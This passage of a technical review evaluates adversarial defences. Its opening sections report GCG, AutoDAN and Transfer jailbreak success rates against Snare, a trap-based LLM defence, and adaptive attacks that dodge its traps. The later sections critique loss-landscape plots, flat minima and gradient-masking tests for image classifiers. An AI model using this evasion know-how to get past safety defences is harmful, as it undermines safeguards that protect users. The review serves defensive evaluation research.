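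Du and colleagues also removed the training terms one at a time and ran the GCG attack on each version of Qwen. The attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in every version, compared with 28% without the defence. The share of final suffixes containing a trap token fell from 20% with the full method to between 5% and 10%. Removing the term that lowers the loss at the traps raised the attacker's loss. The planted minima therefore explain the trap tokens in the suffixes much better than they explain why the attacks fail.

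Extra training on harmful questions does not explain the blocked attacks either, at least for AutoDAN. Ordinary refusal training on the same questions left AutoDAN's success rate at 0.62 on Qwen, 0.14 on LLaMA and 0.20 on Vicuna, while Snare lowered the untraced rate to at most 0.01. With Snare, 96% to 100% of the answers that AutoDAN counted as successes were harmless. This hinders an attack that checks only for refusals, but a more careful check would identify the harmless answers.

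### Adaptive tests

The adaptive tests used only GCG on Qwen. As the attacker avoided more of the trap tokens, the proportion of final suffixes containing one fell from 28% to 1%, so an attacker who knows the traps can almost eliminate the fingerprint. But no attack succeeded, even when an attacker with full knowledge of the traps extended the search from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, which lowered the average loss from 1.190 to 0.952.

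These results are encouraging but narrow. Standard GCG had already failed on the defended Qwen model, so the tests show only that three changes did not make it work. Even zero successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Transfer would be a more demanding test, because it still succeeded in 30.33% of attempts on the defended models. The 1.00% untraced success rate over all five attacks excludes those successes only because they were traced. If an attacker could keep Transfer's success rate while avoiding the traps, the untraced rate would rise to about 7%.

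No one seems to have independently evaluated Snare yet, and the current version of the paper is dated December 1, 2026. Attacks on earlier defences give reason for caution. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes a way around the trap words that Le and colleagues planted in text classifiers.

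### Costs

Snare adds an average of 15.87 MB of memory and almost no delay, while the separate guard models need more than 13,000 MB. Some of the changes in general ability are larger than Du and colleagues' description of them as marginal suggests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.76% to 70.22% for Qwen and from 54.55% to 50.37% for Vicuna. On a science test, Qwen fell from 82.6% to 78.4%, while LLaMA rose from 70.0% to 76.2%. Multiple-choice scores also do not measure whether a model has started to refuse or evade harmless requests, a likely side effect of training it to give safe answers to suspicious prompts.

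## DRIFT: what a flat plot along random directions can show

Du and colleagues presented a rugged loss surface as a sign that Snare hinders attacks. In *DRIFT* (ICLR 2026), Guesmi and Shafique present a smooth, nearly flat surface as a sign that their image defence, also called DRIFT, does not mask its gradients. They plot the loss along two random directions, and such a plot looks flat around almost any image classifier, robust or not.

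### Filters with different gradients

DRIFT puts a small filter in front of an ordinary image classifier whose weights stay fixed. Each filter adds a small learned correction to the picture. The tested version has four filters and picks one at random each time it classifies a picture.

Averaging the gradient over many runs (EOT) works best when the gradients from different runs point in similar directions, which Guesmi and Shafique call gradient consensus. For two filters with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, they measure it as the squared cosine of the angle between them:

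$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}\right)^2$$

The training loss has four terms. One keeps the classifier accurate on unaltered images, and one trains the filters on adversarial examples made against the classifier alone. The other two push the filters' responses towards right angles with each other.

Gradients at right angles to each other make the attack harder, but they do not cancel out. If four gradients have the same length and are all at right angles to each other, their average is half as long as each one. A small enough step along this average raises the loss for all four filters at once.

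### The plot

Guesmi and Shafique took two random directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, and moved up to 3/255 each way along both. They averaged the loss over 128 runs at each point of a 41 by 41 grid, using the same sequence of random filters at every point. The surface was almost a tilted plane, and the loss changed by only 0.00004 to 0.00005 across the window. They concluded that the defence "does not rely on gradient obfuscation per this diagnostic". Gradient obfuscation is another name for gradient masking.

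The plot can reveal steps and plateaus, such as those caused by rounding pixel values. It shows none, but DRIFT's filters contain no rounding, so there was little reason to expect any. Averaging over runs and reusing the same filters also removes the noise that affects an attack using the gradient from a single run.

### Slope along a random direction

The slope of the loss along a direction $u$ of length 1 is $u \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the squared slopes along any $d$ directions at right angles add up to $\lVert g \rVert^2$. A random direction favours none of them, so on average it gets an equal share:

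$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u \cdot g)^2\right] = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{d}$$

The typical slope is therefore the steepest slope divided by $\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 dimensions, the typical slope is 1.8% of the steepest slope. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 dimensions, it is 0.26%.

These formulas predict roughly how flat DRIFT's plot should be. In a separate check on ViT-B/16, one of the four classifiers tested, Guesmi and Shafique found a median gradient length of 1.67. Assuming the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical slope along a random direction is 0.0043, so the loss should change by about 0.0001 along each axis of a window 6/255 wide. The plotted change is somewhat smaller, but gradient lengths varied widely between pictures, from 0.44 at the 5th percentile to 5.72 at the 95th. The plot is about as flat as expected for any network with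 gradients of this size.

An attacker does not pick a direction at random. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, give the largest rise in average loss that the gradient predicts within a per-pixel budget of ε:

$$\max_{\lVert δ \rVert_\infty \le ε} \mathbb{E}[g \cdot δ] = ε\, \lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert_1$$

The right-hand side adds up the absolute entries of the average gradient. In DRIFT's main tests, the budget was 4/255. If the entries of a gradient of length 1.67 follow a normal distribution, the predicted rise is about 8. Even if the gradient were confined to 1% of the pixel values and spread evenly among them, the prediction would be about 1, or 20,000 times the change in the plot. The real loss can curve away from these straight-line estimates, so they do not show that an attack would succeed, only that a random direction reveals little about the direction an attacker would choose.

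### Curvature along a random direction

Random directions dilute curvature even more than slope. If $H$ is the matrix of curvatures, or Hessian, the average curvature along a random direction of length 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u^{\top} H u\right] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{d}$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the curvatures along the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular axes. Suppose the loss around a CIFAR-10 picture has a curvature of 300 along one axis and zero curvature along the other 3,071. The average curvature along a random direction is then 300/3,072, or about 0.098. If we ignore the slope, a step of 0.1 along the curved axis raises the loss by 1.5, while the same step in a random direction raises it by about 0.0005 on average.

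Upward and downward curvatures can also cancel. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, studied this in weight space, but the algebra is the same for inputs. One of their examples is a saddle, a point where the loss curves up along some axes (here 1,000) and down along others (here 800), equally strongly along each. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes through this point showed a saddle. The others usually looked like the bottom of a valley, because more axes curve up than down.

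The same thing happened with real networks. For a ResNet-56 with 855,770 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, the curvatures at the end of training ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9. The loss appeared to be at a minimum in the random plane, but a plane along the eigenvectors with the most extreme curvatures showed the saddle. For DenseNet-121, the eigenvector plane contained a point where the loss was less than a tenth of the lowest value in the random plane.

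In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) found a similar contrast in networks that solve physics equations. The loss looked smooth and evenly curved on random planes around the trained weights, but the Hessian had a few steep directions among many nearly flat ones.

Böttcher and Wheeler therefore recommend plotting along the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest and smallest curvatures. A computer can find these by multiplying the Hessian by single vectors, without storing the whole matrix. Plots over inputs also need the gradient direction, because the loss usually has a slope at an ordinary picture, and a steep slope can lead to an adversarial example even without curvature.

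### The size of the window

DRIFT's window is also far smaller than the attacker's budget. Since the directions have length 1, each axis reaches a Euclidean distance of 3/255, or 0.012, from the picture. An attacker who changes all 150,528 pixel values by 4/255 moves a distance of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 6.1$$

This is about 500 times as far. DRIFT's tests also included attacks with a Euclidean budget of 1, which is 85 times the distance the plot reaches.

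At the end of either axis, a typical pixel value has changed by less than a hundredth of one brightness level out of 255. Saving any picture from the plotted region in an ordinary 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its original value, so the region contains no altered picture that an attacker could store in such a file.

The small loss change supports this reading of the scale. If the directions had been sign vectors, the loss would typically have changed by about 0.04 along each axis, several hundred times the change in the plot.

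A window this small would miss the bumps in networks trained with FGSM even if one axis pointed at them. On CIFAR-10, a full FGSM step of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. A bump halfway along that step is 0.87 from the input image, more than 70 times as far as the window extends.

### A second check along random directions

Guesmi and Shafique also compared the slope calculated from the gradient with the measured change in loss along ten random directions per picture. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the step size. They interpreted this as a sign that the gradients are informative.

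However, the mismatch means little unless it is compared with the size of the slope. With a gradient length of 1.67 and 150,528 dimensions, the typical slope is 0.0043, so the mismatch is at least as large as the slope being checked. If the calculated gradient had been zero everywhere, the median mismatch would have been about 0.003. The check therefore cannot show that the calculated gradient points the right way. Some of the mismatch may come from the calculation, which treated the filters as if they left the picture unchanged.

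The gradient lengths are more useful. Their median of 1.67 is good evidence that the gradients have not vanished. However, masked gradients can also be long, as they were in the network Tramèr and colleagues trained on one-step attacks.

### Attacks on DRIFT

The attack results are better evidence for DRIFT than either check. With a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, Guesmi and Shafique report these accuracies:

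| Classifier | No attack | PGD, attacker unaware of DRIFT | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 84.66% | 76.19% | 53.78% | 50.12% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 76.83% | 50.40% | 49.66% |
| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 76.67% | 48.15% | 47.97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 74.66% | 56.74% | 54.90% |

Without the two terms that separate the filters' gradients, ResNet's accuracy under PGD with EOT was only 3.70%. Neither term directly lowers the loss on an altered picture, so the large improvement from adding them could mean that the network has fewer adversarial examples, that they are harder for PGD to find, or both.

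Averaging more runs per step made the attack stronger. On ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 57.62% with five runs to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with 20. The adaptive attacks in the table used five, so the table probably overstates DRIFT's robustness considerably. Even 38.57% is well above the 7.31% for BaRT, an older defence based on random transformations, although BaRT was tested with a different adaptive attack.

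With only four filters, an attacker does not need to sample them at random. Running each filter once per step gives the exact average gradient in four computations, provided the choice of filter is the only randomness. Five random draws would include, on average, only about three of the four filters. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) points out that the average over a finite set of networks can be calculated exactly. Guesmi and Shafique do not report this attack.

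*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proves for linear classifiers that even an attack using the exact average gradient can fail where another attack would succeed. Suppose a defence picks one of two classifiers at random, and the attacker can move a Euclidean distance of 1. The two decision boundaries are each 0.8 away, in directions at right angles. The average gradient points halfway between these directions, so the attack moves only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither classifier. Moving the full distance straight towards one boundary would fool that classifier, and therefore fool the defence half the time.

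Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC, which goes through an ensemble's classifiers one after another. On CIFAR-10, random ensembles of two networks had looked about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained network when both were attacked with PGD on the average loss, but the ensembles were less robust under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that training an ensemble's members to have dissimilar gradients can inflate its measured robustness. DRIFT trains for dissimilar gradients, so ARC would be a natural test of it, though the ARC work predates DRIFT and does not show that it fails.

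One of DRIFT's experiments comes close to such a test. Guesmi and Shafique made adversarial examples for one filter and tried them on the others. On ViT-B/16, accuracy stayed between 70.95% and 77.30%, so the examples transferred poorly. On Inception-v3, it fell to between 42.50% and 64.17%. The results don't include each filter's accuracy against examples made for that filter. If an example always fools the filter it was made for and no other, DRIFT fails on one run in four. An attacker who can submit the picture ten times would then have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

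No one seems to have published an independent attack on DRIFT. Ye and colleagues cite it as a direct precedent for their own defence, in which gradients from different noisy copies of a picture are also nearly at right angles. Until someone runs stronger attacks, 38.57% is the best available upper bound on the robust accuracy of ViT-B/16 at 4/255, and the smooth plot is not evidence that the true accuracy is close to that bound.

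### Small logits and saturated losses

Scaling the logits changes the loss but not the network's decisions, so it too can make a surface look flat. With two labels and a logit margin of $m$ in favour of the true one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

The table follows a path from a correctly classified picture, with a margin of +1, to an adversarial example, with a margin of −1.

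| Logits multiplied by | Loss at margin +1 | Loss at margin +0.2 | Loss at margin −1 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.698 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.598 | 1.313 | 1.00 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.000000002 | 100 | 100 |

The headings give the margins before the logits are multiplied. With the smallest logits, the surface looks flat up to and past the adversarial example. A plot that shows only the change in loss would make this network look 100 times flatter than the one in the middle row, although an attacker needs the same change to the input to fool either network.

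Very large logits can also produce a flat plot, but for the opposite reason, called saturation. In the last row, the loss stays close to zero while the margin falls from +1 to +0.2. If the plot's window ends there, the surface looks flat, even though the loss rises sharply just outside the window. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability the network assigns to that label, minus 1 if the label is the true one. When the true label's probability is almost 1, all these slopes are almost zero, and so is the input gradient.

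Saturation can stop a gradient attack, as in the ballot-reading networks. Small logits usually do not stop PGD, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. An attacker can avoid both problems by optimizing the logit margin instead of the loss.

### Flatter surfaces in QUB and AdaGAT

Other papers present a flatter surface as evidence of robustness but use more informative directions than DRIFT. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* introduces QUB, a training loss that can replace the usual one in adversarial training. If $f(x)$ is the list of logits for a picture and δ the attack's change, the loss is

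$$L_{\text{QUB}} = L(f(x)) + \big(f(x+δ)-f(x)\big)^{\top} \nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4} \lVert f(x+δ)-f(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the loss on the unaltered picture. The second is the increase estimated from the slope, and the third allows for the greatest possible curvature. The total is never less than the loss on the altered picture. For example, if an attack changes the logits from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the first label is correct, the loss on the altered picture is 1.31 and the QUB loss is 1.35.

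The paper plots the loss surface around one CIFAR-10 image, along the gradient and a random direction. It compares a network trained with FGSM-CKPT, a one-step method that varies the size of the attack step, with one trained with both FGSM-CKPT and QUB. The surface is clearly flatter with QUB. A second version of the plot colours each point by whether the prediction is correct, because correctness does not depend on the size of the logits.

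The paper also averages the largest Hessian eigenvalue over 1,000 test pictures. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most curved direction, so it isn't diluted the way curvature along random directions is. The eigenvalues were generally smaller with QUB. But they measure curvature rather than slope, and they shrink when the logits do. QUB's third term favors smaller logits, much as logit pairing does, which could account for part of the flattening.

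The attack results show what the flatter surface was worth:

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | With QUB | Accuracy under AutoAttack | With QUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.02% | 87.63% | 37.22% | 41.53% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 80.76% | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| PGD | 81.53% | 80.24% | 48.33% | 49.91% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 71.13% | 43.34% | 38.48% |

QUB made most of the tested methods more robust, but it reduced the robustness of FGSM-RS, which starts each FGSM step from a random point. The paper suggests that FGSM-RS often finds poor adversarial examples and that QUB then smooths the surface in the wrong places. If so, a smoother surface can accompany lower robustness. The result also varied with the settings. On a larger network, QUB raised the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS from 45.18% to 46.65%, while a version that phases QUB out during training lowered it to 36.78%.

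The plot and eigenvalues plausibly explain the gains, but the evidence for them comes from AutoAttack. Shrinking the logits can improve robust accuracy only by weakening the attack, and AutoAttack includes a search that does not use gradients.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, judge flatness more by appearance. Their method trains a large network together with a smaller guide network, so that the large network's outputs on attacked images match the guide's outputs on unaltered ones. An extra loss term keeps the guide from getting too far ahead. They plot the loss along two directions, one found by 20-step PGD and the other a random sign vector. They describe their surface as "visibly flatter" than that of LBGAT, the method they build on, but give no measure of the difference.

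DRIFT shows its own network's loss surface twice, with different random directions. This adds little, because the surface looks much the same along most random directions. Repeating the plot for other input images would have been more useful, since a difference between the networks is most likely to appear along the PGD direction.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.23% for LBGAT to 53.87% for AdaGAT. That is a net gain of 164 correctly classified pictures in a test set of 10,000, far too small for plots around a single picture to confirm. TRADES reached 53.40% in the same comparison, less than half a percentage point below AdaGAT.

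The same results show why the choice of attack matters more than the look of the surface. GAIRAT, which weights some training images more than others, had the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD (60.64%) but the lowest under AutoAttack (40.30%).

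## Flat minima in weight space and robustness to changed inputs

QUB and AdaGAT made the loss surface flatter over inputs, but the best-known loss-landscape plots keep the inputs fixed and vary the weights. A network is in a flat minimum if its loss stays low when the weights change a little. Researchers have long associated flat minima with low error on new data, and some also treat them as a sign of resistance to attack. Attacks change the inputs, so the second belief needs an argument connecting flatness over weights to robustness against changed inputs.

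### Filter normalisation

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) moved a network's trained weights along two random directions and plotted the average loss over many pictures, so the surface describes the network as a whole.

How sharp a minimum looks in such plots can depend on how the weights are scaled. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight $a$, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by a weight $b$. It gives the same output for every input with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ as with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. But raising $b$ by 0.1 increases the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second. A plot with fixed steps would therefore show a flatter minimum in the first case and a sharper one in the second, although both networks compute the same function.

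Filter normalisation makes the steps proportional to the weights. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output of a layer. If $d_{i,j}$ is the part of a random direction that belongs to filter $j$ in layer $i$, Li and colleagues rescale it to the length of the filter itself, $θ_{i,j}$:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}\, \lVert θ_{i,j} \rVert$$

In the tiny network, a step of 10% of $b$ now raises the output by 10% in both versions.

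In one experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network once with batches of 128 pictures and once with batches of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the large-batch solution looked like the flatter of the two. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times, so the apparent sharpness mostly reflected the size of the weights. With filter normalisation, the differences in sharpness were much smaller, and the sharper minima had the higher test error.

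The correction is incomplete. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that a layer's outputs can still grow out of control in some networks. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, describes another harmless change to the weights, adding the same vector to every row of the last layer. This shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But it can make the rows much longer, and filter normalisation would then use longer steps and make the minimum look sharper.

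### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

In a linear layer, a change to the input has the same effect as a suitable change to the weights. If the layer computes $Wx$ and an attacker adds $d$ to the input, then

$$W(x + d) = (W + V)\,x \qquad \text{with} \qquad V = \frac{W d\, x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the weights are (3, 1) and the input is (1, 2), so the weighted sum is 5. Adding 0.5 to the first input value raises the sum to 6.5. Changing the weights to (3.3, 1.6) instead has the same effect. Any input change can be matched in this way by a weight change that is no larger in percentage terms. So if no weight change of up to 1% raises the loss on a picture, no input change of up to 1% does either.

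The argument requires the loss for that particular picture to be flat in the direction of $V$, which depends on the attack. A plot of the average loss along random directions does not show whether this is true.

In a deep network, the picture passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the linear last layer. These layers can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features that the last layer receives, and flatness in the last layer's weights does not measure how large that change is. Applying the argument to the first layer instead does not solve this for most image networks, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filters all over the picture, and changing those filters usually cannot reproduce an arbitrary change to the pixels.

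### Adversarial training and sharper minima

Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* that adversarial training did not lead to flatter minima. They had expected that it would, as one might if flat minima made networks robust. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, made one adversarial example of each training picture, and continued training on the original and altered pictures together. They did this separately for FGSM, PGD and stAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness.

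In filter-normalised plots of three defended networks, those with flatter surfaces were more robust. The stAdv network had the smoothest surface of the three and 52.98% accuracy under PGD, followed by the PGD network with 51.20% and the FGSM network with 12.11%. The undefended network did not fit this pattern, since it had the smoothest surface of all four networks and an accuracy of 0%.

Prabhu and colleagues warn that training from scratch might give different surfaces. They do not say whether they computed the plotted loss on the original images, the altered ones or both.

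Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, offer a proof for a much simpler model. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1 and a Euclidean budget of ε, the worst-case loss of logistic regression has an exact formula:

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x \,+\, ε \lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

The attack adds the term $ε\lVert w \rVert$, which curves upwards when $w$ moves in a direction perpendicular to itself. This curvature is proportional to the attack budget $ε$. At the weights covered by the proof, the curvature in every direction perpendicular to $w$ is $ε/(2\lVert w \rVert)$.

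The proof assumes that the weights minimise the worst-case loss of every training picture separately. By Yamada and colleagues' equations, this happens only if every picture, multiplied by its label, is the same vector of length ε. The attacker could then erase each picture, and the loss under attack would be 0.69 for every one, so no useful classifier meets this assumption. The curvature from $ε\lVert w \rVert$ exists at other weights too, but it fades as the model becomes more confident of the right answer under attack.

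The experiments by Yamada and colleagues are therefore better evidence than their theorem. On MNIST 0s and 1s, the surface got sharper as the perturbation budget used in training grew, while training on random noise had much less effect. A ResNet-18 showed the same trend with budget. Each surface shows the loss under that network's own budget, so part of the trend comes from plotting a harder loss. Yamada and colleagues also state that adversarial training flattens the loss over inputs, which fits the one-weight example of Liu and colleagues.

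### Flatness of the robust loss

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion by instead measuring the robust loss, which is the loss on adversarial examples. They reran PGD each time they changed the weights, because an attacker would adapt to the new weights and keeping the old examples would underestimate the loss.

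Their average-case measure is the mean rise in robust loss over ten random weight changes, each up to half the length of the weights in every layer. Their worst-case measure searches for the most harmful weight change within a much smaller limit. All the networks were adversarially trained, mostly ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. This table gives some of the results, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255:

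| Change to standard adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Average rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| SiLU, a smoother activation function | 40.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment, which distorts training pictures | 46.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
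| Extra unlabelled pictures | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all their networks, the robust loss correlated at 0.85 with the average-case measure and 0.54 with the worst-case one. When they measured the average-case flatness of the ordinary loss instead, the correlation was only 0.27. This may explain much of the apparent conflict between studies, since a network can have a flat ordinary loss and a sharp robust loss.

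Flatness and robustness are strongly linked, but there are exceptions. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest minimum in the table but only middling robustness, and SiLU improved robustness while making the average-case measure of flatness worse. Flatness also worsened during training as the network began to overfit, when it lost robustness on test pictures and gained it on training pictures. Stopping earlier improved both flatness and robustness on test pictures, which makes it plausible that flatness helps robustness carry over to new pictures.

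Stutz and colleagues found visual comparisons of flatness unreliable. Training with small batches or with Adam, a common optimiser, improved robustness but made the loss surface look less flat. Networks trained with adversarial weight perturbation had surfaces that looked flat along random directions but very sharp along adversarial ones. Raw curvature was also unreliable. Doubling the weights of the convolutional layers cut the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Robust accuracy stayed the same in both cases because batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, cancelled the change in weights.

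### A local bound from flatness

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) extended the linear-layer argument to deep networks in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They showed that if the loss is flat in the last layer's weights at a picture, it cannot rise much within some small distance of that picture, but their result gives no guarantee beyond that distance.

They treat everything before the last layer as a function $φ$ that turns a picture into features. They assume that the features move at most $K$ times as far as the picture does and always have a length of at least $r$. An input change of size δ then moves the features by at most $Kδ$, which is equivalent to a relative change of at most $Kδ/r$ in the last layer's weights $w$. They measure sharpness as

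$$κ = \lVert w \rVert^2\, \lVert φ(x) \rVert^2 \sum_j p_j (1 - p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of label $j$. For pictures of length at most 1, cross-entropy loss and weights at a minimum, they state that

$$L(x') - L(x) \le \frac{δ^2 K^2}{2r^2}\, κ + \frac{δ^3 K^6}{24 r^3}\, k m$$

with $k$ labels and $m$ features. Flattening the minimum shrinks only the term with κ. Take 10 labels, 512 features, $r = 1$ and an allowed rise in loss of 0.1. Even with zero sharpness, the bound guarantees a distance of only 0.078 if $K = 1$, and 0.00078 if $K = 10$. Walter and colleagues do not present it as a tight guarantee.

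Opazo found an error in the step from one picture to a dataset. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual pictures add up to zero, but each one need not be zero. The bound omits these slopes. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two with one label and one with the other. The best weights give the majority label a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss for that label by 0.0023, over 210 times what the bound allows. Even the bound for a single picture requires the loss to be at a minimum, which cross-entropy on one picture never reaches with finite weights.

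The missing slope term also matters in real networks. Opazo changed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets by 0.1% along the loss gradient, for 2,048 pictures each. In every case, the loss rose by more than the curvature term alone, and the slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. A corrected bound that includes the slope holds for changes to the features, so it still needs a limit on $K$ to cover changes to the picture.

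### Flat regions with the wrong answer

The formula for κ does not contain the true label, so a confident network is flat by this measure even when it is wrong. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum in the formula is 0.18. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02, whichever label is correct.

Walter and colleagues observed this during PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. Sharpness rose as the attack approached the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. The adversarial examples ended up in flat regions that Walter's team calls the "Uncanny Valley". *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can also have a large margin and a very low loss at a correctly classified point while its outputs change arbitrarily fast nearby.

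Walter and colleagues controlled sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant. They did this for four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and followed the loss along weak attack paths. With larger constants, the loss stayed nearly flat for longer and then rose steeply. They found that the flat regions were too small to prevent wrong answers.

Multiplying a ResNet-18's weights by 100 raised its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 from 0% to 93%. But adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the scaled networks every time. The accuracy rose because very large logits cause saturation, which an attacker could undo by dividing the logits by 100.

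### Comparing normal and defended networks by their weights

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* reads a flatter weight surface as a sign of robustness. Its method, PIAT, averages the weights over the course of adversarial training:

$$θ'_t = λ\,θ'_{t-1} + (1 - λ)\,θ_t$$

PIAT gives earlier weights a share λ that grows from about 0.18 after the first pass through the data to 0.93 after 120. The paper plots the loss under 20-step PGD and concludes that PIAT's flatter region "signifies a higher level of robust accuracy". Under AutoAttack, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with PIAT and the paper's logit penalty reached 48.80% robust accuracy, compared with 46.33% for standard PGD training. By the end of training, the gap was wider, with accuracies of 47.97% and 41.36%.

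This claim agrees with the trend that Stutz and colleagues found, since both networks were adversarially trained and the plot shows a loss under attack, but it is too strong as a general rule. The plot scales each random direction to a total length of 1 without filter normalisation, so a difference in weight size could account for some of the flattening.

Evidence from normal and defended networks suggests that flatness in weight space does not go with robustness to changed inputs. Walter and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The flat regions around its input images were about 20 times as wide as the normal network's, but the curvature in its last-layer weights was slightly higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. They attribute this to the defended network's lower confidence. Yu and colleagues' weight plots also did not distinguish a robust network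 from one with 0% accuracy under attack.

A weight-space comparison is therefore most useful between networks that have had similar adversarial training, where a flatter robust loss suggests that robustness will carry over better to new pictures. It cannot show whether a defence masks its gradients, because the robust loss in these plots comes from PGD. If PGD fails to find adversarial examples for a network, it will probably fail at nearby weights too. The surface would then look low and flat even if every picture had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

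## Measurements that test what a plot suggests

Several other measurements can show whether PGD has missed adversarial examples. Some compare the results of different attacks, and others record how a single attack moves across the loss surface.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
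|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack has probably got stuck at a local maximum |
| A black-box attack, which does not use the gradient, beats one that does | An attacker with more information should do at least as well |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
| An attack with no budget limit leaves some pictures correctly classified | The attacker could replace the picture completely |
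| A larger budget hardly raises the attack's success | The larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows |

They warn that these signs may miss some cases. For instance, a weak black-box attack may do worse than a gradient attack even when the gradient is masked.

Gomes ran most of these tests on CIFAR-10 networks and added another sign, a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. The table gives accuracies at a budget of 8/255 unless a heading gives a different one. The last column is the average cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to an image. Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation are published variants of adversarial training.

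| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| PGD-trained | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| FGSM-trained | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Feature Scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

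Feature Scattering shows how a masked network can pass most of the tests. PGD beats FGSM, an unlimited budget reduces accuracy to zero, and the black-box attack SPSA lowers accuracy by only half a point more than PGD. The clearest warning is that doubling the budget lowers accuracy under PGD by only 6 points. The same change lowers it by 26 points, from 59.0% to 33.0%, for a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled pictures.

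### Putting a number on masking

The cosine in the last column is one of the measures Gomes proposed for comparing the extent of masking:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\cos\left(δ_{\text{FGSM}},\, δ_{\text{PGD}}\right)\right]$$

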